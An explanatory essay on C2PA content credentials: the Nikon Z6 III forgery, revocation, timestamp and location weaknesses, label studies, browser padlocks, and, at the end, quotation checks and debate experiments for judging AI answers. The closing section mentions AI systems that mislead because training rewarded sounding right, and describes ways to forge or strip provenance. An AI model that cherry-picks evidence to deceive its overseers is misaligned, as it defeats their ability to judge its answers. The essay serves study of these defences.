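Nikon released a firmware update for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 that added C2PA signing. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let it sign a picture it had not taken. He first got it to sign an image from a second camera that had no certificate, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, which an online validator accepted.

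Horshack controlled only his own equipment. The camera held a genuine certificate and signed the picture itself, so he did not have to steal a key or break any cryptography. The pug made this forgery obvious, but a validator can't check whether a scene is plausible, so a believable fake would have looked like any other photograph from that camera. His demonstration doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw to deceive people.

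Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon therefore also had to *revoke* the certificates, which means declaring that nobody should trust them any more.

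Sources disagree about when Nikon revoked the certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but Nikon's own email points to September. The email, reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, told customers that all certificates issued up to the suspension "will be invalidated". PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published on 22 September, reports that Nikon sent the email late in the previous week and that Horshack's forgeries already failed when someone forced a validator to check for revocation. The revocation had therefore taken effect by 22 September. That date also fits a remark by Golaszewski and colleagues, in a paper dated 23 April 2026, that one validator still accepted the pug "over six months later".

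The validator accepted it because revocation works only if validators check for it, and by default the available tools did not. In the test by Golaszewski and colleagues, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. A Verifieddit user would have got the right result without learning the reason, and would have had little basis for explaining it to someone whose validator disagreed.

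Revocation also harms honest users. Nikon warned customers by email that the credentials on their existing images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Genuine photographs taken in those first days, of a flood for example, lost their credentials along with the forged ones.

### Dates, places and verdicts that can change

The most serious flaw that Golaszewski and colleagues report is the failure to check for revocation, because a forger with a compromised key can then produce a manifest that passes every other test. Their full study examined version 2.2 of the specifications and a selection of validators, and their policy summary extends the findings to versions 2.3 and 2.4. Part of the work used formal methods, in which researchers model a protocol mathematically and search the model for outcomes that should be impossible.

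C2PA relies on outside services to issue trusted timestamps for signatures. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so an attacker needs only a copy of the file to swap one timestamp for another. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a test image, and validators displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original. An old flood picture could therefore pass for one taken this week. A reader could discover the swap by finding an earlier copy. The researchers recommend preventing it by having the camera put timestamped evidence inside the part of the manifest that it signs.

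Location data has a similar weakness. The specifications let a camera leave some bytes out of the hash, partly so that a photographer can later delete the location without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored its GPS coordinates in these unprotected bytes. When the researchers changed the coordinates in a Pixel photograph, the validator Proofmode Verify missed the change and displayed the false location. A caption on the flood picture could therefore name the wrong river, and the credential would seem to confirm it. Someone who knows the area might still recognize from the scene that the location is false.

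Validators can also disagree without being attacked. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute this to missing information, such as the version number, lenient rules, and a certification process that doesn't examine source code. Some tools gave conflicting answers about whether AI had made a particular image. An attacker who notices such a disagreement can send people to whichever validator gives the answer the attacker wants.

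Some credentials stop validating as they age. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because of expired certificates, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential like this can lapse before that period ends. Because unaltered files can fail validation, a failed check is weak evidence of tampering.

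Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails five security goals. Only two of these are C2PA's own, that validators can detect changes to a manifest and to the protected part of the file. The researchers added agreement about the timestamp, consistency between validators and protection of the whole file. Their argument that C2PA fails its own two goals depends mainly on revocation, and therefore on an attacker who has a compromised key or device. They call the underlying cryptography "battle tested". An attacker without a key that validators accept still can't alter the protected part of a newspaper's signed photograph and keep the newspaper's signature.

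One of the researchers, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent critic of C2PA, but the case rests mostly on specific files that anyone can run through a validator, rather than on opinion. The files show that the attacks are possible, though nobody has measured how often people use them.

### The coalition's reasons and its repairs

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. In the only method it permits, a validator asks an online service about a particular certificate, so the service's operator may learn which signer's pictures someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that this method causes the privacy problem. A validator could instead download the full list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA's specifications forbid such lists. Their argument is persuasive because downloading the list would remove the reason for making checks optional.

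C2PA's more general defence is that credentials were never meant to judge truth. That answers a complaint about staged photographs but not the complaint about revocation, because under C2PA's own standard, the test is whether provenance data is "valid and trusted", and a certificate its issuer has withdrawn is hard to describe as either. C2PA does publish a list of security threats with countermeasures, but it gives no estimate of how likely or how damaging each threat is.

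Version 2.3, published in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of the suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. According to Young and colleagues, version 2.3 also lets a signing certificate indicate how secure the signing device is. A validator could use this to treat a picture signed in a guarded data centre differently from one signed on a phone, though platforms still have to work out how to explain this difference to users.

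C2PA also runs a conformance programme, launched in 2025, that certifies cameras, software, validators and certificate authorities. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes the programme as validating whether a product correctly creates, signs and reads manifests. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves, does not examine how their products work, and sets no security requirements for validators.

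Both accounts may be partly right, because the programme has stricter requirements for products that sign media than for products that check it. It has two security levels for signing products, and Google (2025) explains that it requires evidence backed by secure hardware. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel Camera app had reached the higher level. No comparable requirement makes validators check for revoked certificates, and the Nikon forgery survived validation.

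The top rating does not guarantee secure signing either. Google cautions that the security of any claim depends on the app, the operating system, and the latest security patches for both. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid credential describing it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app.

### Losing a manifest and finding it again

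Most people who want to hide a picture's origin can do it without forgery, because some platforms remove the manifest for them. Goedecke, a software engineer, reports that an image loses its manifest when it is sent as a Facebook message and downloaded again. LinkedIn also strips manifests, as described earlier. Part of the reason is that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which becomes expensive across billions of pictures.

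Some apps have started to show credentials, including Google Messages, which added them in September 2026, according to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026). To check a picture, a user presses and holds it, taps "Info" and looks for a section on how it was made. The feature works only on Android, and this information doesn't appear for files without a credential.

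IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that only 15 of the 6,845 images (0.22%) that the organisation's software fetched from May to July 2026 carried a manifest. The count doesn't distinguish images that were never signed from images that lost their manifest after signing, but in both cases the viewer sees no credentials.

A newspaper can prepare for this with the watermark and fingerprint described earlier, which let a validator find a stored copy of the manifest for a picture whose manifest has been removed. The validator tries the watermark first and compares the hash in the stored manifest with the hash of the file. If there is no readable watermark, it can search for a similar fingerprint.

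How much this recovers depends on what else happened to the file:

| What the validator finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| An attached manifest that passes every test | This is an exact copy of the signed file |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | This is an exact copy of the signed file |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a different hash | Something has changed, and it may be trivial or serious |
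| Only a similar fingerprint | This may be the same picture |
| None of these | Nobody signed the picture, or someone removed every trace |

The first two rows cover the 20 high-confidence results among the 60 in the analysis by Young and colleagues. They allowed three possible outcomes for the manifest and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, which gives 75 combinations. Of these, they counted 60 that could arise from known attacks and errors. Some combinations are far more common than others, so 20 in 60 isn't a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall in the last row until more people use C2PA.

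The outcome in the second row may also be rarer than it sounds. Social media companies usually recompress uploaded pictures, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that any recompression changes the hash even if the picture looks the same. The watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the file will no longer match the manifest's hash, which puts the result in the third row. Recovery therefore works best on sites that strip the manifest but leave the picture unchanged. Other platforms could do better by validating the original at upload and then signing their compressed version, and Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding manifests in this way.

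Fingerprints can't be removed from a file because they aren't stored in it. But different pictures can share a fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person look at each possible match. This requires storing at least a small copy of every picture, which costs much more than storing a code.

Even a first-row result is only as reliable as the security of the environment where the signing happened. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support high confidence, since its owner can tamper with it at leisure. They propose a *secure enclave*, an isolated part of the device's hardware that protects signing. An enclave that only guarded the key would not have stopped Horshack, whose camera signed the wrong picture even though its key stayed secure. The device also has to secure the path from the image sensor to the signature.

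### Real pictures that look synthetic and synthetic ones that look real

Young and colleagues worked through three attacks on the people who read provenance results. These are scenarios, so they come with no success rates.

In one attack, the attacker wants a real photograph to look fake. The attacker only has to make an insignificant change to a copy with an ordinary AI editing tool, which then signs the file and accurately records that AI modified part of it. If a website reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated or modified", people may dismiss a photograph of a real flood, for example, as fake. A validator could expose the trick by showing the original picture beside the new one and marking the region that changed.

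An AI label can also cast doubt on a real image when no attacker is involved. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's AI detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. Full Fact describes the images only as apparently real, so some of the labels may have been correct. But "made or edited" covers everything from an invented scene to a small touch-up, so a politician whose real photograph gets this label has to persuade people that it is real.

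A vague result can also make fake media seem more authentic than it is. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested an image of Donald Trump, the politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course. Google's AI tools had generated the whole picture, but Google's chatbot Gemini described the mascot as an addition to a real photograph of the two men. Google's new public website can check for watermarks directly, but only in media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Media with no detected watermark could still come from another company's generator.

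In the second scenario, an attacker removes the provenance marks from a synthetic picture and signs it again with a certificate stolen from someone's device, adding an assertion that a camera took it. The forgery passes until somebody reports the theft and the list of trusted signers changes. Young and colleagues therefore want that list updated after every incident. The Nikon case suggests that this won't be enough. Nikon learned of the problem within about a week and withdrew its certificates within a month, but a leading validator still accepted the forgery the following spring.

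The third attack needs no certificate. Many cameras write the date and place into a file without signing them, and an attacker can edit these entries to present an old disaster as a current one. A validator that ignores unsigned data would not display the false date, but one that shows everything it finds would display it in the same panel as information that is secure.

### A credential and a watermark that disagree

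An AI generator's watermark can remain in a picture whatever the manifest contains. It could therefore expose a false assertion in the manifest, but only if the two are compared. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that did this. A validator checks the manifest and a separate detector checks the pixels, and both can report success even when the manifest contradicts the watermark.

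Researchers watermarked 500 AI-generated images and attached a manifest to each that recorded an edit but did not mention AI. The specification allows that omission, so they needed no stolen key and altered no signature. Their scenario assumes an attacker who controls an AI image and a program that will sign it. The manifests passed their checks, while the watermarks still identified the images as synthetic.

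Their remedy is software that reads both signals and flags any conflict between them. They tested it on 500 images, each in four combinations of manifest and watermark, and on 1,500 versions that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. It classified all 3,500 files correctly.

The perfect score is less surprising than it looks. The watermark carried 256 bits, and the detector reported a match if at least 192 of them were right. An unmarked picture should get about 128 right by luck, with a standard deviation of

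√(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8 bits

The threshold is therefore eight standard deviations above chance, so accidental matches are practically impossible if the bits behave like coin tosses. All the test images were AI-generated, including those standing in for authentic photographs, which had a manifest and no watermark. The software correctly identified which signals were present, but the test did not measure whether it could tell real pictures from synthetic ones.

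Nemecek and colleagues argue that when an attacker removes the watermark, its absence is observable. But an honest photograph has no AI watermark either, so the absence would give the viewer no reason for suspicion. This limits the joint check to catching people who are careless or don't know the watermark is there.

The researchers also signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves. A validator that checks the trust list should report such a signer as unknown. They defend this choice by arguing that the flaw lies in what the manifest omits, and that a commercial certificate would go through the same steps. This argument is reasonable as far as the specification goes, but it leaves open how readily an editing program with an accepted certificate would sign an imported AI image without recording its origin.

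Even so, comparing the two signals takes little effort and would expose some forgeries that currently pass. It can only help with images that carry both, and many generators supply neither. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

Lawmakers are trying to raise those numbers. According to a January 2026 summary by Young and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. In August 2026, Masnick (2026) wrote in Techdirt that the EU's rules had forced Anthropic to watermark its models' text. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators were still amending in January 2026, requires AI providers to mark their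 output from August 2026. Large platforms must keep and display provenance data from January 2027, and camera makers must offer provenance features from 2028. The Act also requires AI providers' marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that such marks are feasible, since novices can already remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove the best invisible ones.

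## What a present or missing provenance mark tells a reader

Even where laws require provenance marks, not every picture will have one, so readers have to judge unmarked items as well as marked ones. How much a mark should change a reader's mind depends on how often honest items carry it compared with deceptive ones.

### The arithmetic of a mark

Suppose that 5% of the items a reader sees are deceptive. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an item with the mark is one of them:

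P(deceptive | mark) = 0.05 × P(mark | deceptive) / [0.05 × P(mark | deceptive) + 0.95 × P(mark | honest)]

The same formula works for an item without the mark if we replace each chance of carrying the mark with the chance of *not* carrying it. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Case | Honest items with the mark | Deceptive items with the mark | Chance of deception if the mark is present | Chance of deception if it is missing |
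|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and easy to forge | 95% | 90% | 4.75% | 9.52% |
| Common and hard to forge | 95% | 5% | 0.28% | 50% |
| Rare and impossible to forge | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5.05% |

A common mark that is easy to forge barely changes the reader's original 5% estimate that an item is deceptive. If the mark is hard to forge, a marked item is much less likely to be deceptive and an unmarked one is much more likely to be. In that case, out of 10,000 items, 475 honest ones and 475 deceptive ones would lack the mark, so an unmarked item is as likely to be deceptive as not.

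None of the items that carry the mark are deceptive, but only 95 of the 10,000 items carry it. Of the 9,905 without it, 500 are deceptive, so a missing mark raises a careful reader's suspicion only from 5% to 5.05%. While so few items are marked, someone can strip the mark from a file without making readers much more suspicious.

A missing provenance mark becomes stronger evidence of deception only slowly as more honest items are marked. If 5% of all items are deceptive and none of those carry the mark, the chance that an unmarked item is deceptive is 9.5% when half of honest items are marked, 34% when 90% are, and 84% when 99% are. It passes 50% only when about 95% of honest items are marked. IPTC found a manifest in 0.22% of the images it counted.

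Adoption by a particular publisher can matter more than adoption across the web. If a newspaper signs 99% of its photographs, an unsigned picture bearing its name deserves the 84% suspicion even if nobody else signs anything. This assumes that the reader knows how often the newspaper signs its photographs and that no website has stripped the signature from the file.

Opening a citation gives the reader evidence beyond what the mark shows at a glance. Suppose the reader starts with a 4.75% chance that a claim is deceptive, and cited sources support 90% of honest claims but only 20% of deceptive ones. Finding support then lowers the chance of deception to 1.1%. If attackers have planted sources that support 90% of their deceptive claims, finding support leaves the chance at 4.75%.

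### How people read a damaged credential

People may not reason this way. In the main experiment on C2PA-style credentials, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed. Each person rated the same nine posts twice, first without credentials and then with credentials they could click to open. They rated how much they trusted the picture or video and how much they agreed with a claim about it, both on 5-point scales.

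About half the participants saw only normal credentials. The rest saw a mixture of three states: normal, *incomplete* (someone had edited the file without updating its record) and *invalid* (someone had tampered with the record). The researchers left these terms unexplained to imitate a person's first encounter with credentials on a real platform.

The table shows the average change in ratings after credentials appeared. A claim counts as true if it matches what the picture or video really shows.

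| Credential | Trust, true claim | Agreement, true claim | Trust, false claim | Agreement, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with no other states | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

All the changes except the two smallest were statistically significant. Normal credentials helped people reject false claims, especially those about composite pictures, where agreement fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points. That supports the checkability view, but the researchers wrote the records, based mostly on what the fact-checking site Snopes had uncovered. Each deceptive picture therefore came with an accurate account of how it was made, which a forger would not supply.

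The rows cover different posts, so comparing people who saw the same post with different credentials is a fairer test of how a damaged credential affects trust. Trust in one genuine news article was 1.13 points lower when its credential was invalid than when it was normal. For another article, trust was 0.48 points lower when the credential was incomplete. Each figure comes from a single article, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other material.

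Some loss of trust is reasonable after tampering, but a record can be incomplete just because someone edited the picture in software that doesn't support C2PA. If honest and deceptive pictures are equally likely to have gaps in their records, a gap shouldn't change a reader's opinion of the picture. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. One participant liked a colour change because it signalled that "there could be a problem with the image", when it signalled a problem with the record. Participants rated their own understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5 on average.

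This confusion lets an attacker discredit a real photograph just by damaging the credential on a copy of the file, though an intact copy from the publisher would expose the tampering. Credentials can also fail by accident, as the one on the Arizona election image did.

### What a missing AI label suggests

Every post in the second round of that experiment had a credential, so the results don't show how people treat a missing one. Experiments on AI labels provide closer evidence, but those labels are warnings about a picture, whereas a camera credential supports its authenticity. People may therefore take a missing AI label as a sign that the picture is real.

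*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports an April 2025 experiment with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Everyone saw six real news photographs and six images made or altered with AI, and judged whether each event had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057, about a fifth as much.

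Part of that rise is reasonable. Half the images were AI-made, but once three carried labels, only three of the nine unlabelled images were. A reader who knew this should have lowered the chance that an unlabelled image was AI-made from 50% to 33%, a much bigger change than people's ratings showed. The mistake that matters is believing an AI image that the labels missed, and the evidence that this became more common is weak. The rise was significant for real photographs but smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study was too small to show whether the two differ.

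The experiment also labelled a random selection of the AI images. On a real platform, deceivers are less likely than honest people to disclose their use of AI and more likely to remove the label. Suppose a feed has 80 real photographs, 15 honest AI images and 5 deceptive ones, and only the honest AI images carry labels. An unlabelled image is much less likely to be AI-made than an image picked at random from the whole feed (5.9% compared with 20%), but slightly *more* likely to be deceptive (5.9% compared with 5%). A reader would therefore be wrong to take the missing label as a sign of honesty.

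Other experiments differ on the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero. Its analysis suggests that labels made later unlabelled AI images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and that these two effects cancelled out.

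Labels can also change whether people believe the claim beside an image. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and within each group half had an AI image and half had a human-made one. As lawmakers would hope, labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims shown with AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

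But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made photographs. In this experiment, a correctly placed label carried no information about whether a claim was true, because AI images accompanied true and false claims equally often. Participants didn't know that, and outside the experiment, a realistic AI image beside a news claim may be a fair reason to doubt it. Participants were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones with labels, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.47 without them on a scale where 0 is guessing, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

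Studies also disagree about whether labels change how true people think content is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels lowered belief even in true posts, while *It Works When It Works* found that they had no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. For text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made articles seem less accurate, but the effect was smaller when the researchers first drew readers' attention to the use of AI in writing. The effect may therefore shrink as people get used to AI content.

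Many people already doubt unmarked pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants whether some AI images had lacked a label, and 67% of those who had seen a perfectly labelled feed said yes, though the question may have prompted that answer. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the image was a real photograph. Such readers start with a suspicion far above 5%, and a small credit line they don't notice won't lower it.

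These results don't transfer directly to citations or credentials. Participants in these experiments couldn't open a label to inspect a source, as a reader can with a citation. A missing credential should also make a reader slightly more suspicious of an image, while a missing AI label should usually make them less inclined to think it's synthetic. Real feeds contain both kinds of mark, so when an image has neither, the reader has one less reason to trust it and one less reason to doubt it.

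Adding marks that vouch for content might help. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), cited by Pawelczyk and colleagues, warnings on some false news headlines made the unmarked ones seem truer, but the effect disappeared when a "Verified" mark appeared alongside the warnings. Readers can't yet see that contrast in a feed where almost nothing carries a credential.

### When the sender chooses to stay silent

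According to one theory in economics, when someone could reveal information but doesn't, people should assume the worst. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or stay silent. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, at 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 will prove their quality. That leaves silent sellers with a 1, 2 or 3, who average 2, so sellers with a 3 will prove theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until only the worst sellers are silent.

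Jin, Luca and Martin tested how people interpret silence with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about the hidden numbers, so senders earned more by hiding low numbers. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would respond.

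The game gave receivers much better grounds for suspicion than a missing credential does. Every sender could prove the number at no cost, nobody could lie, and receivers knew a number existed. Most photographers, however, can't sign their pictures, and a platform may have removed the signature of someone who did. The closest match to the game is an unsigned picture from a newspaper known to sign everything.

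Readers of an AI answer may not even notice that something is missing, because they can't see which retrieved pages the system left out. They also don't get the repeated feedback that helped in the game, since they rarely learn which answers omitted something important.

### What happened to browser security marks

Web browsers provide the longest record of how such marks perform under attack. A padlock beside a web address meant that the browser had an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to the site and that a certificate confirmed the site's control of that address. Like a valid C2PA signature, it did not mean that the site's owner was honest.

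Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to log in several times while a simulated attacker interfered with the login page. The clues became more obvious with each attempt:

| What would have revealed the attack | People who still entered a password |
|---|---|
| The padlock and "https" were missing | 63 of 63 |
| A picture the customer had chosen for the bank to show at login was also missing | 58 of 60 |
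| A full-page warning replaced the login page | 30 of 57 |

Most participants were university students, and some played a role with an invented account. Those who used their own accounts were more careful, but 23 of 25 still entered their password without their chosen picture, and 8 of 22 entered it after the warning page. Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so the experiment can't show exactly how much better the warning worked than the other clues. A later experiment, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, found that neither higher pay nor prompting people to think about security made such pictures more effective.

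The missing picture should have stopped almost everyone from logging in. The bank showed it at every login and told customers not to log in without it. Even if the bank failed to show it 1% of the time and the chance of an attack was still 5%, by Bayes' rule its absence would raise that chance to 84%. High adoption therefore makes a missing mark informative, but people still have to notice that the mark is missing and act on it.

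The fake page replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. A customer who believed that upgrades hid the picture on 20% of visits should have put the chance of an attack at only 21%. An attacker who removes a provenance mark can therefore reduce suspicion by giving an innocent reason for its absence, and has many plausible ones to choose from because platforms do strip credentials.

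Browsers later added a stronger mark, showing an organisation's name beside the address if its site had an *extended validation* certificate. To get one, the site's owner had to prove its legal identity. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested the mark at Google by hiding the name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and comparing them with another 1% who could see it. Each group included millions of browsers. They measured how often people left a site, submitted forms, let Chrome fill in card details and downloaded files.

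Hiding the name changed almost none of this. People who could see the name were more likely to click on the panel with details about the site, so the mark attracted some attention. The test imitated an attacker with a perfect copy of a site, because everything except the name looked normal. It could not show whether a missing name would help someone already suspicious of an odd address. It also could not detect some kinds of caution, such as using a throwaway password.

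Two studies give little reason to expect that a new icon alone will correct what people infer from a provenance mark. Thompson and colleagues tested 14 variations in how browsers showed names and addresses, and none significantly improved people's understanding of login pages. Feng and colleagues likewise found no significant differences between designs or names for the credential icon. Young and colleagues want regulators to support one standard design if they require visible marks, partly to limit confusion when attackers target it. A standard design could still make marks easier to recognise.

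Google replaced Chrome's padlock in 2023 and explained why in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). By then, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. The padlock had been useful when HTTPS was rare, but TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* quotes Google as saying that nearly all phishing sites now displayed it too. In Google's research, only 11% of participants correctly understood what the padlock meant. The FBI had already told people in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a padlock, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

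The padlock had become like the common, easily forged mark in the Bayesian example, although attackers didn't have to forge anything. They got real certificates for their own sites, so the padlock correctly showed that the connection was encrypted, even when a criminal ran the site. HTTPS still worked, but its success had made the padlock nearly useless for telling honest sites from dishonest ones.

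AI citations may already be in a similar position, since a system can attach them to both true and false claims. But a reader can follow a citation to a page that may contradict the answer, unless an attacker planted that page. The details behind a padlock give a reader little help in judging whether a site is honest.

Media credentials are harder to obtain than ordinary website certificates, because validators are supposed to accept only signers on a trust list. Extended validation certificates are therefore a closer comparison, and they share a weakness with credentials, since the name shown may mean little to the public. The finance site Mint, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc.", and some participants in the experiment by Feng and colleagues didn't know what to conclude when "Adobe" appeared as a picture's signer. But browser studies may underestimate how much a name helps someone who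 opens a photograph's credential. That person has already decided to ask where the photograph came from, while someone logging in to a bank wants to finish a task.

Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings about danger over quiet signs of safety. Their conference slides use the example of a car's dashboard, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light. Browsers can follow this advice because HTTPS is now so common that a page without it stands out. Signed pictures are not yet that common. If a platform warned about every unsigned picture in the Bayesian example with the rare, unforgeable mark, it would put warnings on 9,905 of every 10,000 pictures, and 9,405 of those pictures would be honest.

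## Whether quotations chosen by an untrusted AI can inform a judge

Readers learn little from a bare mark, so some AI systems also quote the passage that supports their answer. Readers can then weigh the evidence without opening the page, but whoever selects the quotation also decides what to leave out. This matters most when the AI system may mislead, for example because training rewarded it for sounding right.

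### What an exact match guarantees

In *exact-match quotation*, software confirms that the quoted words appear in the source. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a simple version:

1. The model marks part of its text as a quotation from a document.
2. Software searches the document for the same words.
3. If it finds them, it labels the quotation as verified, and otherwise as unverified.
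4. The person or model judging the answer sees the labels, along with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

GopherCite prevents mismatches instead of labelling them. When the model writes a quotation, software restricts it to text that appears in the retrieved page. Menick and colleagues report that without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after brief training.

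In some current products, software extracts the quotation instead of relying on the model to write it. Anthropic describes a citations feature that splits documents into sentences and passes them to its model, Claude, with the user's question. Claude writes its citations in a standard format, and software converts each one into a location in a document and extracts the text there. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation therefore includes a guarantee that every citation points to a real place in the documents supplied, but not that every claim has a citation. Anthropic tells developers who use the feature to extract a list of fields from a document to check that each field has at least one citation.

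None of these methods ensures that the quoted words support the claim. The chatbot that confused simvastatin with fexofenadine could quote the FDA page on the juice lowering the amount of a drug, leave out which drug, and still pass an exact-match check.

### The limits of GopherCite

Menick and colleagues warned in 2022 that verified quotations can be cherry-picked. In their example, a quoted study convinces a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. On a disputed question, a quotation can also make one side's opinion look like settled fact.

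GopherCite gave only one quotation per answer, but some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument that connects them. For other claims, such as the earlier one about US presidents and AI research, a short supporting quotation probably doesn't exist.

Requiring a quotation can push a system towards false answers, as in the Red Bull case. If no page denies that the drink gives people wings, the system has nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer. GopherCite also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

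The quoted source may itself be wrong. Menick and colleagues did not think a list of trusted sites would solve this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. They suggested adding a second AI system that looks for evidence against the answer and could expose a misleading quotation by quoting something else. They did not test this idea, but other researchers tested a version of it the following year.

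### One adviser or two opponents

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges to answer questions about science fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a *debate*, two advisers who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In a *consultancy*, the judge heard from only one such adviser, whom the researchers assigned the wrong answer half the time. Advisers could write whatever they liked, but software highlighted any words that came directly from the story. A single adviser could quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so the limit on quoted text per round was the same in both formats.

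The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy.

Khan and colleagues used similar questions, with AI advisers that submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts. This time, debate helped. Twenty-one trained human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and AI judges without advice were right 48% of the time.

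| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | Humans | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Humans | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Humans | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

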